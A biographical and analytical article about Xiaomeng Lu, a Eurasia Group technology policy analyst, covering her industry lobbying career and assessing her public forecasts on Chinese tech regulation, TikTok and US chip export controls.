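# Xiaomeng Lu: career and public analysis of China's technology policy

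## Education and early career in technology trade policy

Xiaomeng Lu is a technology policy analyst specialising in China. She is a director at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, where she works in the geo-technology practice. The practice studies how technology, international politics, markets and regulation affect one another. Eurasia Group lists her main subjects as technology competition between the United States and China, artificial intelligence and semiconductor supply chains. Reporters at CNBC, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal have used her analysis in stories about TikTok's American business, Chinese restrictions on rare earths and Huawei's phones.

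Lu spent roughly eight years, perhaps more, working for technology companies that wanted Chinese rules softened or delayed before she began forecasting those rules for investors. People consult her partly because of this experience. Information about this period comes mostly from short professional biographies that her employers and conference organisers wrote to recommend her. These biographies agree on the main facts but give few dates.

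Lu earned a bachelor's degree in international economics and trade at Renmin University of China, in Beijing, and a master's in international trade policy at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, in California. Her biographies do not give dates for either degree. In her early writing, she treats Chinese technology rules much as a trade economist would, as costs that somebody has to bear and that somebody else might be persuaded to lower.

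### Six years at a trade association

Her first documented employer is the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association for large technology companies, where she spent six years. The dates are approximate. *Xiaomeng Lu*, a speaker profile from the think tank ITIF, which hosted her on a panel about national AI strategies in July 2018, already lists her at her next firm. If she had left ITI by then, she joined it no later than mid-2012. Eurasia Group gives her ITI title as "global policy director", but the biographies from her next job don't mention her ITI title.

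A trade association lets competing companies speak jointly. This is useful when a foreign government writes the rules, because a company that complains alone may lose the goodwill of the officials who license its products. ITI's policy staff coordinate this work. DigiChina's *Alexa Lee*, a profile of another member of ITI's global policy staff, describes the job as organising information and advocacy around the members' priorities.

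The work usually starts with a draft rule. In May 2026, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, released draft rules on security labels for internet-connected cameras. The United States Information Technology Office (USITO), which represents American technology companies in Beijing, called for comments, according to its *Policy & Industry News*. Staff then have to work out what the rule would require. Naomi Wilson of ITI told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that this can be hard because Chinese authorities often use technical standards to implement regulations and sometimes introduce the standard before they finish the regulation. This leaves companies unsure how to apply the standard, or whether it counts as one.

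If comments do not work, the association can ask its own government for help. USITO (2014) sent American officials a list of priorities for that year's Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a regular negotiation between the American and Chinese governments. The dozens of pages covered matters as specific as a Chinese indicator system for clean production and an energy-efficiency standard for servers.

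An older ITI campaign shows how these steps fit together. In late 2003 China announced that foreign chipmakers would have to use WAPI, a Chinese encryption scheme for wireless networks that did not work with the international Wi-Fi standard. ITI's president, Rhett Dawson (2005), told the same commission that China had given the specification only to several domestic producers, and that any foreign manufacturer that wanted to sell wireless equipment in China had to take one of these competitors as a production partner.

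Internet News' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* reported that ITI opposed the rule by arguing publicly for a single global standard, inviting China to help write it, and working with USITO and the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard. ITI also joined the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Semiconductor Industry Association in a letter to the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick. China backed down at the next session of the Joint Commission, according to Internet News' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline*. The associations had supplied the argument and a united front, but Dawson's own account gives much of the credit to pressure from the Bush administration and Congress, which had most of the leverage.

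Lu's main reported success at ITI was similar but is described in far less detail. According to ITIF's profile, she led a coalition of industry groups that won the "indefinite delay" of a Chinese manufacturing regulation. The biographies do not name the regulation, the year or the other groups. The regulation was probably not WAPI, since China had suspended that by 2005 and Lu's six years at ITI most likely ended more than a decade later. The environmental measures in USITO's submission are closer in time and subject, but nothing in the submission connects them with her.

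The same biographies say that the delay saved global manufacturers "billions in potential losses". The figure is an estimate of costs that companies never paid, and nobody can check it without knowing which rule was at stake and what compliance would have involved. The WAPI case also suggests caution about how much credit for such a result belongs to the leader of an industry coalition. An indefinite delay is still valuable to manufacturers, even though it is weaker than a repeal and leaves the government free to return to the rule.

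Accounts of Lu's advocacy have broadened slightly over time. Her biographies from 2018 and 2020 describe one regulation and one delay. Eurasia Group's current version refers to "successful advocacy campaigns" that led to the suspension of several "regulatory regimes", and it no longer identifies them as Chinese. Lu may have succeeded more than once, but the earlier, more specific wording is safer to rely on.

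### Market access work at Access Partnership

Lu then moved to Access Partnership, a consultancy that advises technology companies on public policy. She was International Public Policy Manager around July 2018, and by June 2020 she was Senior Policy Manager and led the firm's China practice. Her speaker biography at MIT Technology Review says that she obtained favourable policy outcomes for very large companies, which it does not name, in eight places, including China, India, Japan, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

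Her best-described work there was in China, where, according to Eurasia Group, she helped leading American financial and cloud computing companies enter the market during the trade war, the exchange of tariffs between the United States and China that began in 2018. This kind of work concerns market access, a foreign company's legal and practical ability to sell in a country. Companies that sold services had difficulty mainly with licences, ownership rules and the treatment of data, and much less with tariffs.

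For a financial company, one barrier was the 2017 Cybersecurity Law. TechNode's *Data localization is going global* (2020) explained that operators of "critical information infrastructure", which includes finance, needed official permission to send data abroad. Such rules are a form of data localisation, the requirement to store or process data inside a particular country. They affect a central part of some financial services. A bank that uses AI to catch fraud, for example, may need to notice that a customer who lives in Shanghai has just used a card in Nairobi, which it can do only by combining data from both places. Nigel Cory, a trade policy researcher whom TechNode interviewed, said that companies could run a copy of the system inside China and pass less specific data to the global one, but he called such solutions complicated and costly.

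China restricted foreign ownership and control of cloud services, so foreign providers generally reached Chinese customers through local partners that ran the data centres. Amazon's cloud business worked with two Chinese companies, one in Beijing and one in Ningxia, and Microsoft's ran in the data centres of 21Vianet, a Beijing company. Lu's biographies do not link her with Amazon or Microsoft. According to the Uptime Institute, a data centre research body, foreigners may now invest in data centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan, but they still face joint-venture rules elsewhere.

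Much of the law was unfinished, so knowing its text was only a start. Triolo, Sacks and colleagues (2017) found in *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On* that regulators had kept wide freedom to decide what counted as critical infrastructure. Draft regulations had added cloud computing to the list, several agencies were competing for authority, and the office in charge of security reviews was staffed with people borrowed from elsewhere in the government. A company that complied with every written rule could still not know which agency would review it or what test that agency would use.

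A consultant who knew the agencies could reduce that uncertainty, though probably not remove it. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US-China commission that companies sometimes get around a barrier through informal understandings with officials, and that such arrangements make the system as a whole less predictable. Lu's biographies from this period advertise her knowledge of how government agencies, Chinese companies, foreign businesses, industry groups and the media interact to produce policy. They do not specify how many of her clients got into China, or on what terms.

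### Her writing on data rules

While Lu led the China practice, the Washington think tank New America carried a short biography of her, as did DigiChina, a project that began there and translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Her fullest argument from these years appeared in June 2020 in The Diplomat, a magazine about Asian affairs.

Two local plans prompted Lu to ask, in *Is China Changing Its Thinking on Data Localization?* (2020), whether Beijing was about to loosen its restrictions on sending data abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, had published a plan for a free trade port on the island of Hainan that included a pilot project for "secure cross-border data flow". Shanghai had issued a five-year guideline for its free trade zone, with options such as offshore data centres and a list of companies that could reach the global internet directly.

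Both plans were hard to reconcile with the Cybersecurity Law and Chinese censorship, so it was unclear whether they reflected a real change of policy or local officials testing what would be allowed. In 2018 Hainan's government had announced that tourists in certain zones would be able to use Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but the plan disappeared from the official website within hours. Lu gave two reasons to think that 2020 was different. Han Zheng, a member of the Communist Party's top committee, had visited Hainan in November 2019 and spoken specifically about opening up data governance. The Shanghai document was also still online weeks after its release and had been widely covered in the Chinese press. Outsiders studying Chinese policy have to use indirect evidence like this, and Lu claimed only that the authorities had shown "mild interest".

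She attributed the timing to the economy. China's output had shrunk by 6.8 percent in the first quarter of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and officials at every level were trying to keep foreign investors. This gave Beijing its own reason to consider foreign companies' complaints about data localisation, which they had made for years and which the Obama and Trump administrations had both raised in trade talks.

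The most distinctive part of the article covers lobbying by Chinese companies. Alibaba and Tencent were expanding overseas, and the draft rules limited where they could process data. Both produced studies of the economic harm. Lu wrote that Chinese internet companies privately pressed regulators for a more lenient approach, and that they loosened the first draft slightly and delayed the final rules by more than two years. She names no officials or meetings, so readers have to take some of this on trust. Her account does correct the common picture of a contest between Western companies and the Chinese state, since the largest Chinese platforms wanted much the same thing as Microsoft on this issue.

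The article concludes that the free trade zones give technology companies an opening to shape policy. Shaping policy was also the business of the firm that employed her, so readers may want to discount her optimism a little. Her second article for the magazine, listed on The Diplomat's *China data localization* page, covered a less hopeful subject, what Hong Kong's national security law would mean for technology companies in privacy, cybersecurity, data and trade.

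By October 2020 Lu had moved to Eurasia Group, and her view of the zones had changed little. She told TechNode that Chinese officials had always argued among themselves about new technology. When the internet was new, they had asked how the party could keep control of the country and still gain economic growth, and she said they were now looking for a similar balance with data. She also cited the government's plans for a digital currency as a motive, which the June article had not mentioned.

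Lu identified the right places to watch and the right pressure on Beijing about four years before China eased its national rules, but the rules first became stricter. In 2022 China introduced what DigiChina's *Moving Data, Moving Target* (2024) calls a cumbersome regime for transferring data abroad, which would have disappointed a company that had planned in 2020 for early relief. In March 2024 the CAC replaced that regime with rules that exempted some companies from filings and reviews for everyday data, although parts of the new system remained unclear. The free trade zones remained a testing ground. In April 2026 USITO's news page reported that Shanghai had released a new "negative list" for its zone, which lists the data that still needs official clearance before it leaves the country.

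## Her role at Eurasia Group and in the business press

Lu moved to Eurasia Group between June 2020, when she still led Access Partnership's China practice, and 21 September, when a Fortune reporter quoted her under her new title. No public source gives the exact date. Her new job was to tell clients what governments would probably do next.

### What the company sells

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, founded Eurasia Group in 1998 and at first ran it alone from a cubicle at the World Policy Institute in New York. He first covered the countries of the former Soviet Union, hence the firm's name. Eurasia Group's *Who We Are* describes it as the first firm devoted exclusively to explaining political risk in foreign markets to investors and executives. The firm now has offices on four continents and studies industries as well as countries.

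Eurasia Group's clients include hedge funds that trade on large economic trends, institutional investors, family companies and multinationals, according to *Eurasia Group*, its profile on the recruitment site Handshake. Clients receive research every day and can join regular conference calls. The company's *Political risk advisory* puts the most emphasis on "unfettered access" to the analysts by phone, email, video or in person.

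This access matters because a written forecast rarely answers a client's exact question. For example, a fund that owns shares in a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines might read in a research note that the Dutch government will probably follow Washington in restricting sales to China. The fund manager can call the analyst and ask how confident she is, which machines the rules would cover and what would change her mind. According to the company's recruitment profile, clients hope to profit from political events as well as protect themselves.

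Eurasia Group added its geo-technology practice fairly late. Paul Triolo, a co-author of the 2017 study of China's Cybersecurity Law, founded it. An undated profile from SEMI, a semiconductor industry association, calls it the firm's newest practice. A biography of Triolo that ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, last updated in July 2018 shows that the practice existed by then, but its exact starting date is unclear.

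Triolo trained as an electrical engineer and worked for a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley, then spent more than 25 years in the US government, mostly studying China's rise as a technological power. At Eurasia Group he set out to build a team that spanned regions and subjects, from cybersecurity to blockchain. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Paul Triolo*, he also worked closely with financial clients there.

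Most of the team's work is private, but a few reports are public. Eurasia Group's *The Digital Silk Road*, published in April 2020, examined how Chinese companies were spreading cloud services, mobile payments and other technology abroad, and how Huawei influenced technical standards for 5G networks. The report came out before Lu joined and listed four contacts: Triolo as practice head, Kevin Allison as director, an associate and an analyst who covered China.

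Triolo has since left, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations now lists him as a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, another advisory firm. Eurasia Group's *Geotechnology* lists telecommunications, supply chains and "technology sovereignty" among the practice's current areas, and it puts competition between the United States and China first among the issues the team analyses. It now also covers several topics in artificial intelligence, including the technology's effects on energy and jobs.

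### Her duties and how they changed

Lu started at Eurasia Group as a senior analyst. The Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Xiaomeng Lu on China’s Tech Crackdown* (2021) introduced her as a director on 14 October 2021, so the company had promoted her within about sixteen months of hiring her.

Eurasia Group calls Lu "a director in" the practice, and "director" and "practice head" were separate positions in the 2020 report. Journalists sometimes shorten her title to "director of" the practice, which makes her sound like its head. She may have more authority than her title suggests, but the title alone does not show that she runs the team.

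The company has described her subjects in at least three ways:

| Version of the biography | Position | Subjects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably autumn 2020 | Senior analyst | Cybersecurity, data protection, AI, internet governance, 5G, trade |
| Copy from September 2025 | Director | Data governance and privacy, big tech antitrust, AI, digital trade |
| Copy from November 2026 | Director who oversees the team's research agenda | US-China technology competition, AI, semiconductor supply chains |

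The first version of the biography accompanied Eurasia Group's notice of a Bloomberg Television appearance in which Lu discussed the planned share sale of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. The newest list of subjects had appeared by 3 March 2026, so Eurasia Group rewrote the biography in roughly the six months before that date.

The rewrite replaces data rules and antitrust with chips and the rivalry between the two governments, which shows what the company now wants clients to consult her about. It is a poor guide to when her work changed, because five items from 2023 on Eurasia Group's list of her media appearances already concern chips or the technology rivalry, at least two years before the biography was updated. The press list is also biased, since reporters choose what to ask about and they asked a great deal about chips that year. Still, the two sources together suggest that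 her work shifted gradually, starting well before the company updated her page. The new biography does not mean that she has stopped studying regulation, which overlaps with all three subjects it lists.

The line about overseeing the research agenda is less clear, but it probably means that she helps decide which questions the team studies and which can wait. That would be a larger job than writing her own forecasts, though the company may only be describing her existing work more fully. The company does not say how many people she supervises.

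Biographies on other sites are even less reliable about her current work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, still had the older list of subjects in April 2026. DigiChina still listed her as working at Access Partnership that August, six years after she left.

### What "Analysis by Xiaomeng Lu" means

The New York Times, the Financial Times and Bloomberg had quoted Lu before she joined Eurasia Group, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography from her years at Access Partnership. Eurasia Group was better known than Access Partnership, and her work there covered a much wider range of questions.

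Her company page lists a CNN Business story from 30 January 2023 about ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and the new export controls on China. Three Wall Street Journal stories from later that year cover Beijing's preference for chip and AI executives over internet tycoons at its annual political meetings (March), China's options for retaliating against American investment restrictions (August), and Huawei's new phone (September). The 2024 entries include a Nikkei Asia piece about Donald Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley and one in Singapore's Straits Times about TikTok. Later entries include the New York Times in October 2025 and CNBC, Bloomberg Television and Al Jazeera in 2026.

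Nearly all of these carry the label "Analysis by Xiaomeng Lu", which looks like a byline, but in at least one case she was almost certainly a source for a reporter's story rather than its author. The list credits her this way for *The US and China are caught in a technology trap*, an article about China's ban on chips from the American company Micron that Foreign Policy published in June 2023. What appears to be the same article, reprinted by Vandenbroeck in *China's Technology Trap*, refers to Lu in the third person. She makes two remarks near the end, that China was trying to "drive a wedge between Western allies" and that South Korea was in the worst position of the countries caught between the two powers. The article gives considerably more space to Shehzad Qazi of the advisory firm China Beige Book, and it also quotes Triolo, by then at a competitor.

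The label may be accurate in other cases, but the list does not separate articles she wrote from articles that quote her or programmes that interviewed her. The safest reading is that she supplied some of the analysis. The Technology Policy Institute similarly lists her as "author" of two podcast episodes in which its staff interview her. These are long conversations in which she can explain her reasons and the hosts can question her about them, and they are probably the fullest public account of her thinking since she joined Eurasia Group.

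The Foreign Policy Research Institute has a contributor page for Lu, which implies an article, a talk or some other piece of work. The page contains only her biography, so it is unknown what she contributed.

### How far quotations can be trusted

Lu's full forecasts go to clients, and the public sees only the parts that reporters quote. Elegant (2020), *Another Jack Ma company could break the world's IPO record*, is the Fortune article that first gives Lu's new title. It quotes her on Ant Group's decision to sell its shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai and avoid New York. Lu attributed the decision to American "attacks on Chinese companies, particularly tech companies". Speaking as if she were the company, she said that it had no large American market and was raising no money there, so it should look elsewhere.

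Lu's explanation is plausible. American regulators had blocked Ant's purchase of the money transfer company MoneyGram in 2018, and Congress was considering a bill that could force Chinese companies off American exchanges. But the article also reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Hong Kong and Shanghai had been Ant's first choice. Both accounts could be true, since political hostility may be why Ant preferred to list closer to home. The quotation doesn't show whether Lu had spoken to anyone at Ant or was inferring its motives from events, or how confident she was. Ant declined to comment.

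Lu was also careful in the same article to say that there had been no "wholesale abandonment" of American exchanges, and Elegant names three Chinese companies that had listed in New York that summer. Without that remark, Lu would have come across as more certain that the two markets were separating.

Short quotations are also hard to score as forecasts. Checking a forecast requires knowing what the analyst expected, by when and with what probability. A quotation of one or two sentences usually explains something that has already happened, and it seldom includes a date when it does look ahead. Her public remarks can therefore show which way she expected events to go, and sometimes that she was wrong, but they can't be used to calculate how often she was right.

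Being quoted in several outlets can make Lu's record seem stronger than it is. GZERO Media, a news company that often quotes her, was created in 2017 by Eurasia Group, which owns it. Bremmer is president of both companies, and GZERO Media lists Justin Kosslyn, a special adviser to Eurasia Group, as its interim publisher. GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*, about the Chinese AI startup, quotes Lu in two sentences, and an earlier article on the American chip controls of December 2024 quotes her at slightly greater length. Both articles name her employer but do not mention, where they quote her, that it owns GZERO Media. A privacy notice on the site does call GZERO an affiliate.

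The affiliation makes an appearance in GZERO weak evidence of her reputation, because GZERO's reporters have an obvious reason to start with their colleagues, while reporters at The Wall Street Journal can call any analyst they like. It does not make her comments there wrong, and both articles also quote specialists from outside the company, including researchers at Georgetown University.

Her employer also has a commercial interest in how she describes political events. A political risk consultancy gets more business when executives believe that politics is dangerous and hard to understand, and each quotation in a business newspaper is free advertising for the firm. This could encourage an analyst to make a dispute sound more serious than it is.

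The company also benefits from access to officials, including in China, which could create pressure in the opposite direction. On 4 December 2026 the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met Bremmer in Beijing and said he hoped that American companies, Eurasia Group among them, would convey "more rational and objective voices", according to *Chinese vice premier meets president of Eurasia Group* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua also reported that Bremmer was willing to keep contributing to better relations. The meeting shows that the Chinese government, whose behaviour Lu forecasts, cares about what her employer says, and that the company has some reason to stay on good terms with it, though nothing connects the meeting with Lu's work. Eurasia Group says that its analysis is free of political bias and the influence of private interests.

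The main protection against both pressures is that clients pay for forecasts they can use. A fund that loses money on a bad forecast can take its business elsewhere, a penalty academics and newspaper columnists rarely face. This gives Lu a good reason to be accurate, particularly about events only weeks away, such as a new export rule. The incentive is weaker for claims about Chinese policy ten years from now, because a client may renew its subscription several times before anyone knows whether they were right. Clients may also stay for the conversations and background knowledge even when some predictions fail. Because the company keeps its client reports private, outsiders cannot tell whether her forecasts there have been more or less accurate than her remarks to the press.

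## Her analysis of China's regulation of technology companies

The Ant Group share sale that Lu discussed with Fortune in September 2020 never took place. Chinese regulators halted it on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Over the following year the authorities investigated, fined or wrote new rules for many of China's platform companies, which connect users, sellers or workers online.

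Lu gave her fullest public account of this campaign in an October 2021 interview with the Technology Policy Institute, while in quarantine on her way into China. She explained her reasons, and some of her forecasts are specific enough to check.

### Why the campaign began

Lu said that for 15 or 20 years before the campaign, platform companies had worked under very relaxed regulation. Political leaders prized innovation, so companies that seemed innovative could exploit gaps in the rules. Eventually the leaders decided that these companies had profited from cheap labour and loose regulation without producing as much technological progress as the party wanted. They also came to see some business practices as a threat to the party.

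The history supports her on commercial regulation, though the state was never lax about political content. In *Cyberspace Governance in China*, Lee (2022) describes an early period in which the authorities built censorship into the network but gave little attention to regulating online business, and private entrepreneurs filled the gap.

Lu also thought that "common prosperity", a slogan about reducing inequality that President Xi Jinping promoted in August 2021, summed up the campaign's political goals. The slogan cannot explain why the campaign began, since Xi's speech came about nine months after regulators stopped Ant's share sale. It better explains why the campaign spread that summer to tutoring, video games and the treatment of delivery workers, which have little to do with financial risk or monopoly.

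Her other explanation was that regulators everywhere felt they were losing power to technology companies. Governments had once tried to rein in banks because banks were the most powerful companies in the economy. She did not know whether the technology industry would end up as heavily regulated as banking.

Lu doubted that Chinese leaders knew how far they would go. She expected them to proceed mostly in small steps, overshoot in places and retreat a little after a few years. Lee was more sceptical of any retreat. He argued that the campaign followed from the state's decades-old goals and warned foreigners not to expect the old permissiveness to return when economic conditions changed.

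Both were partly right. In January 2023 a senior financial regulator said the clean-up of the platforms' financial businesses was basically complete, and in February 2025 Ma sat in the audience when Xi met leading entrepreneurs. The government softened its treatment of the companies but kept the data and algorithm laws it had passed in the meantime.

Lu said that nervous companies had less room to try new ideas. She also mentioned the view, probably held by a minority, that the campaign could push money and engineers from consumer apps into robotics, quantum computing and self-driving cars. She expected the party to eventually steer the platforms towards such projects. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, have since become major developers of AI models, but this is weak evidence for that view because ChatGPT's success gave them a strong commercial reason to do so.

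### Tutoring and antitrust fines

In July 2021 the government restricted private tutoring, and shares in the largest tutoring companies collapsed. Lu thought investors had overreacted. In virtual meetings with people in Beijing, she had asked parents whether their children still had tutors, and some said yes. They told her to read the rules closely. Companies could not teach children between about 6 and 15 at weekends or in school holidays, but could still do so after school on weekdays. They could also teach older pupils and prepare students for foreign admission tests. She concluded that the industry would become much smaller and less profitable, but that the strongest companies would survive.

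This was a useful correction to the headlines, but she left out the rule that probably mattered most to shareholders. Companies that taught school subjects to younger children had to become non-profits and could no longer raise money on the stock market for that work. The policy also called for similar treatment of high-school tutoring, so older pupils were a riskier market than she suggested.

New Oriental and TAL, two of the largest companies, stopped teaching school subjects to younger children at the end of 2021. Both survived, New Oriental partly through the overseas test preparation Lu had mentioned and partly by selling food on livestreams. Lu was right that the leading companies would last, but they did so by abandoning much of the business she had expected to shrink.

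Lu also thought that foreigners exaggerated the antitrust cases. She cited fines of $2.8 billion for Alibaba and more than $500 million for Meituan, a food delivery company, and said that these were only 4 percent of the companies' annual revenue. Her dollar figures are accurate, but the percentage is correct only for Alibaba, which paid 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its domestic revenue for 2019. Meituan paid 3.44 billion yuan (about $530 million), or 3 percent of its domestic revenue for 2020. Chinese law allowed fines of up to 10 percent.

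She argued that these cases were narrower than the European Union's approach. The EU was then drafting the Digital Markets Act, which designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers" and gives them a long list of duties in advance. In the Chinese cases, regulators punished particular conduct. Alibaba and Meituan had pressed merchants to sell only through them. Lu described both this practice and the use of AI to charge richer customers more as somewhat unique to China. That overstates the difference, since competition authorities elsewhere also pursue companies that demand exclusivity. Her broader point, that Beijing did not want to drive Alibaba out and give its market to a state-owned company, has held up well.

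The comparison with Europe depends on which measures one includes. The two fines were narrower than the European law, but a Chinese platform also faced security reviews, content rules and sudden policy changes, often with little chance to challenge a decision in court. Two weeks after the interview, China's market regulator published draft guidelines that sorted platforms by size and gave the largest extra duties, an approach closer to Europe's.

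### DiDi's security review

DiDi, the ride-hailing company, was in much worse trouble than Alibaba. It raised about $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. The CAC, the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review of the company two days later and soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's main app.

The CAC is unusually powerful for an internet regulator. Lee explains that it is the executive office of a cybersecurity commission that Xi has chaired since its creation in early 2014. The leadership set up the commission partly because too many agencies shared responsibility for cybersecurity, and the CAC has steadily gained duties since then. A company under CAC review is therefore dealing with an agency close to the top of the party.

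Scott Wallsten, who hosted the interview, asked how a taxi app could threaten national security. Lu replied that national security was "a very fluid term" and said that DiDi had once worked with a research centre to map the working hours of Chinese ministries from their employees' rides. Data like this could reveal officials' daily routines, and DiDi had about 90 percent of the market.

The CAC had extended its review twice, and Lu reasoned that after such a long review it was unlikely to announce that everything was fine. She expected it to demand a major change in the company's structure within a few months of the end of the investigation. This could mean the departure of top executives, a delisting from New York or a state-owned shareholder.

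On 3 December 2021, seven weeks after the interview, DiDi announced that it would leave the New York Stock Exchange, and it completed its exit in June 2022. In July the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, one million yuan each. The published findings mostly concerned the illegal collection of personal information, such as passengers' facial recognition data. The CAC said it had also found serious national security problems, which it would not describe.

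Lu correctly predicted the most important outcome, that the review would end badly and cost DiDi its American listing. She was wrong about the order of events, since the delisting came before the investigation closed, and she did not mention a fine. Cheng and Liu kept their jobs at the time, and no state company publicly took a controlling stake.

The forecast deserves somewhat less credit than the result suggests. Lu named three possible outcomes and did not say which was most likely, and press reports that July had already mentioned a delisting and a state investor as possible penalties. Her contribution was to treat the long review as bad news when investors could still have hoped that DiDi would get only a warning.

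### The dispute over audits

DiDi's exit came during a separate dispute that threatened every Chinese company listed in New York. American law requires inspectors to check the work of listed companies' auditors, but China had long refused to let the inspectors examine audit papers freely, partly because the papers might contain state secrets. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove a company from American exchanges if inspectors could not check its auditor for three years in a row.

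Lu told the Technology Policy Institute that Chinese and American officials were still talking, but that she and Eurasia Group thought the talks were unlikely to produce a meaningful result in the immediate future. The firm saw no way to resolve the issue and expected Chinese companies to leave American exchanges in about two and a half years if nothing changed.

She also said that the two governments were, ironically, "pretty aligned". The chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission was warning investors about the risks of Chinese shares, while Beijing was making it very hard for companies with a lot of data to list abroad, so neither government seemed to have much reason to save the arrangement.

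In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a requirement that Chinese officials take the lead in on-site inspections. On 26 August American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that gave American inspectors access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December their agency announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. This removed the immediate threat that Chinese companies would be delisted from American exchanges.

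The agreement came ten months after the interview, so Lu's narrow claim about the "immediate future" may still have been correct, but her larger judgement that there was no way out was wrong. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced in August 2022 that they would leave New York. But in the spring of 2024, at the end of Lu's two-and-a-half-year period, more than two hundred Chinese companies still traded on American exchanges, including Alibaba.

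Eurasia Group may have put too much weight on the political hostility between the governments and too little on what a mass delisting would have cost China. In 2020, by contrast, Lu had expected economic weakness to push Beijing to relax its data rules. By spring 2022 China's economy was weak again, and its officials had a strong reason to reassure investors.

### Rules on algorithms and AI

In the same interview, Lu discussed a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, products or jobs a user sees. She said it would stop platforms from measuring every gig worker against the best performer. That ban was in separate guidance on food delivery from July 2021, but the draft did include protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The final regulation, which took effect in March 2022, also lets users switch off personalised recommendations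 and forbids companies from using people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, one of the abuses Lu had described.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) treats this regulation as the first of China's three main rules on algorithms and AI. The second, from 2022, covers synthetic images, audio and video, and the third covers generative AI.

There is very little public record of Lu's views on the later rules. ITIF's listing for the July 2018 panel on national AI strategies does not record what she said. Any comments by her on the 2023 generative AI measures, or on the Chinese AI rules of 2025 and 2026, are hard to find. Every version of her Eurasia Group biography has mentioned AI, so her clients have probably heard much more.

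Her 2021 remarks fit the later generative AI measures. She said that platform companies now had to worry about whether their algorithms represented the party's values, and the measures require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Confino (2023) reported in *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* that the measures would cover every publicly available chatbot and that the CAC would oversee them.

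The measures also became milder during drafting, which fits her view that regulators experiment and sometimes step back. The CAC's first draft required training data and chatbot answers to be "true and accurate", which no company could have guaranteed. It also gave companies three months to adjust a model that produced forbidden content. The legal scholar Angela Zhang found in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* that the final version weakened these demands considerably, and attributed this to China's ambition to lead in AI.

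China has since required companies to label AI-generated content, starting in September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law that mentions AI directly took effect in January 2026. According to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Regulation of AI*, by October 2026 legal scholars were comparing how China and Europe regulate AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotionally intense conversation.

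### TikTok

In TikTok's case, the US government restricted a Chinese platform. A law that President Joe Biden signed in April 2024 required ByteDance to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025. Otherwise, app stores could no longer offer TikTok and hosting companies could no longer serve it (Fortune, 2025). An appeals court upheld the law on 6 December 2024.

Eurasia Group lists Lu's analysis with a Straits Times story about that ruling, *TikTok's American future hangs by a thread after court upholds ban* (Garekar, 2024). The story reports that American experts, whom it does not name at that point, thought TikTok could at best hope for the Supreme Court to give it some time while it separated its American operations. Lu may have been one of them, but this is too little evidence to attribute the view to her.

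The experts correctly predicted the outcome but not which institution would bring it about. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The Christian Science Monitor reported that TikTok shut down the next day and came back after Donald Trump said he would delay the ban. His legal authority to do so was doubtful, because the law allowed a delay of up to 90 days only if significant progress had been made towards a sale, and ByteDance had shown no willingness to sell.

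Beijing could also block a sale, since its export rules cover recommendation algorithms, but it reacted with restraint to the December ruling. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that TikTok had never mattered as much to Chinese leaders as Huawei or the chip companies.

The deal closed in January 2026. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX, each took 15 percent of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle stores American users' data, and the venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on that data. This arrangement closely resembled "Project Texas", ByteDance's own proposal from 2023, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

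ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, although the 2024 law prohibits the two companies from cooperating on running an algorithm. When the terms emerged, Zhang argued in *A TikTok deal China will love* (Asia Global Institute, 2025) that this arrangement favoured China. She warned that ByteDance would keep influence by supplying updates, and that China's export rules would let Beijing use the app as a bargaining tool.

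In the 2021 interview, Lu said that the algorithms behind apps like TikTok surpassed those of American competitors in many ways. If she was right, the American owners would find the algorithm hard to replace, so the licence gives ByteDance more influence than its 19.9 percent stake suggests.

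## Her analysis of chip controls and US-China competition

US chip policy limits what American and allied companies may sell to China. Lu has discussed this policy publicly since at least 2021 and has been sceptical of both the controls and the subsidies that accompany them.

### How the controls work

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. Since 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required companies to get a licence to sell China AI chips above a set performance level or the machines that make advanced chips. At first, it refused applications by default. The department also restricts chip sales through the Entity List, which names organisations to which companies need a licence to export specified items. A listed company may be unable to buy ordinary American parts that an unlisted company can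 buy freely.

The controls also bind companies outside the United States. Swanson and Tobin, writing in the New York Times in October 2025, traced this to a 2020 measure against Huawei. It barred companies worldwide from shipping Huawei any product that contained American parts or was made with American equipment or software. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the measure covered almost all advanced chips.

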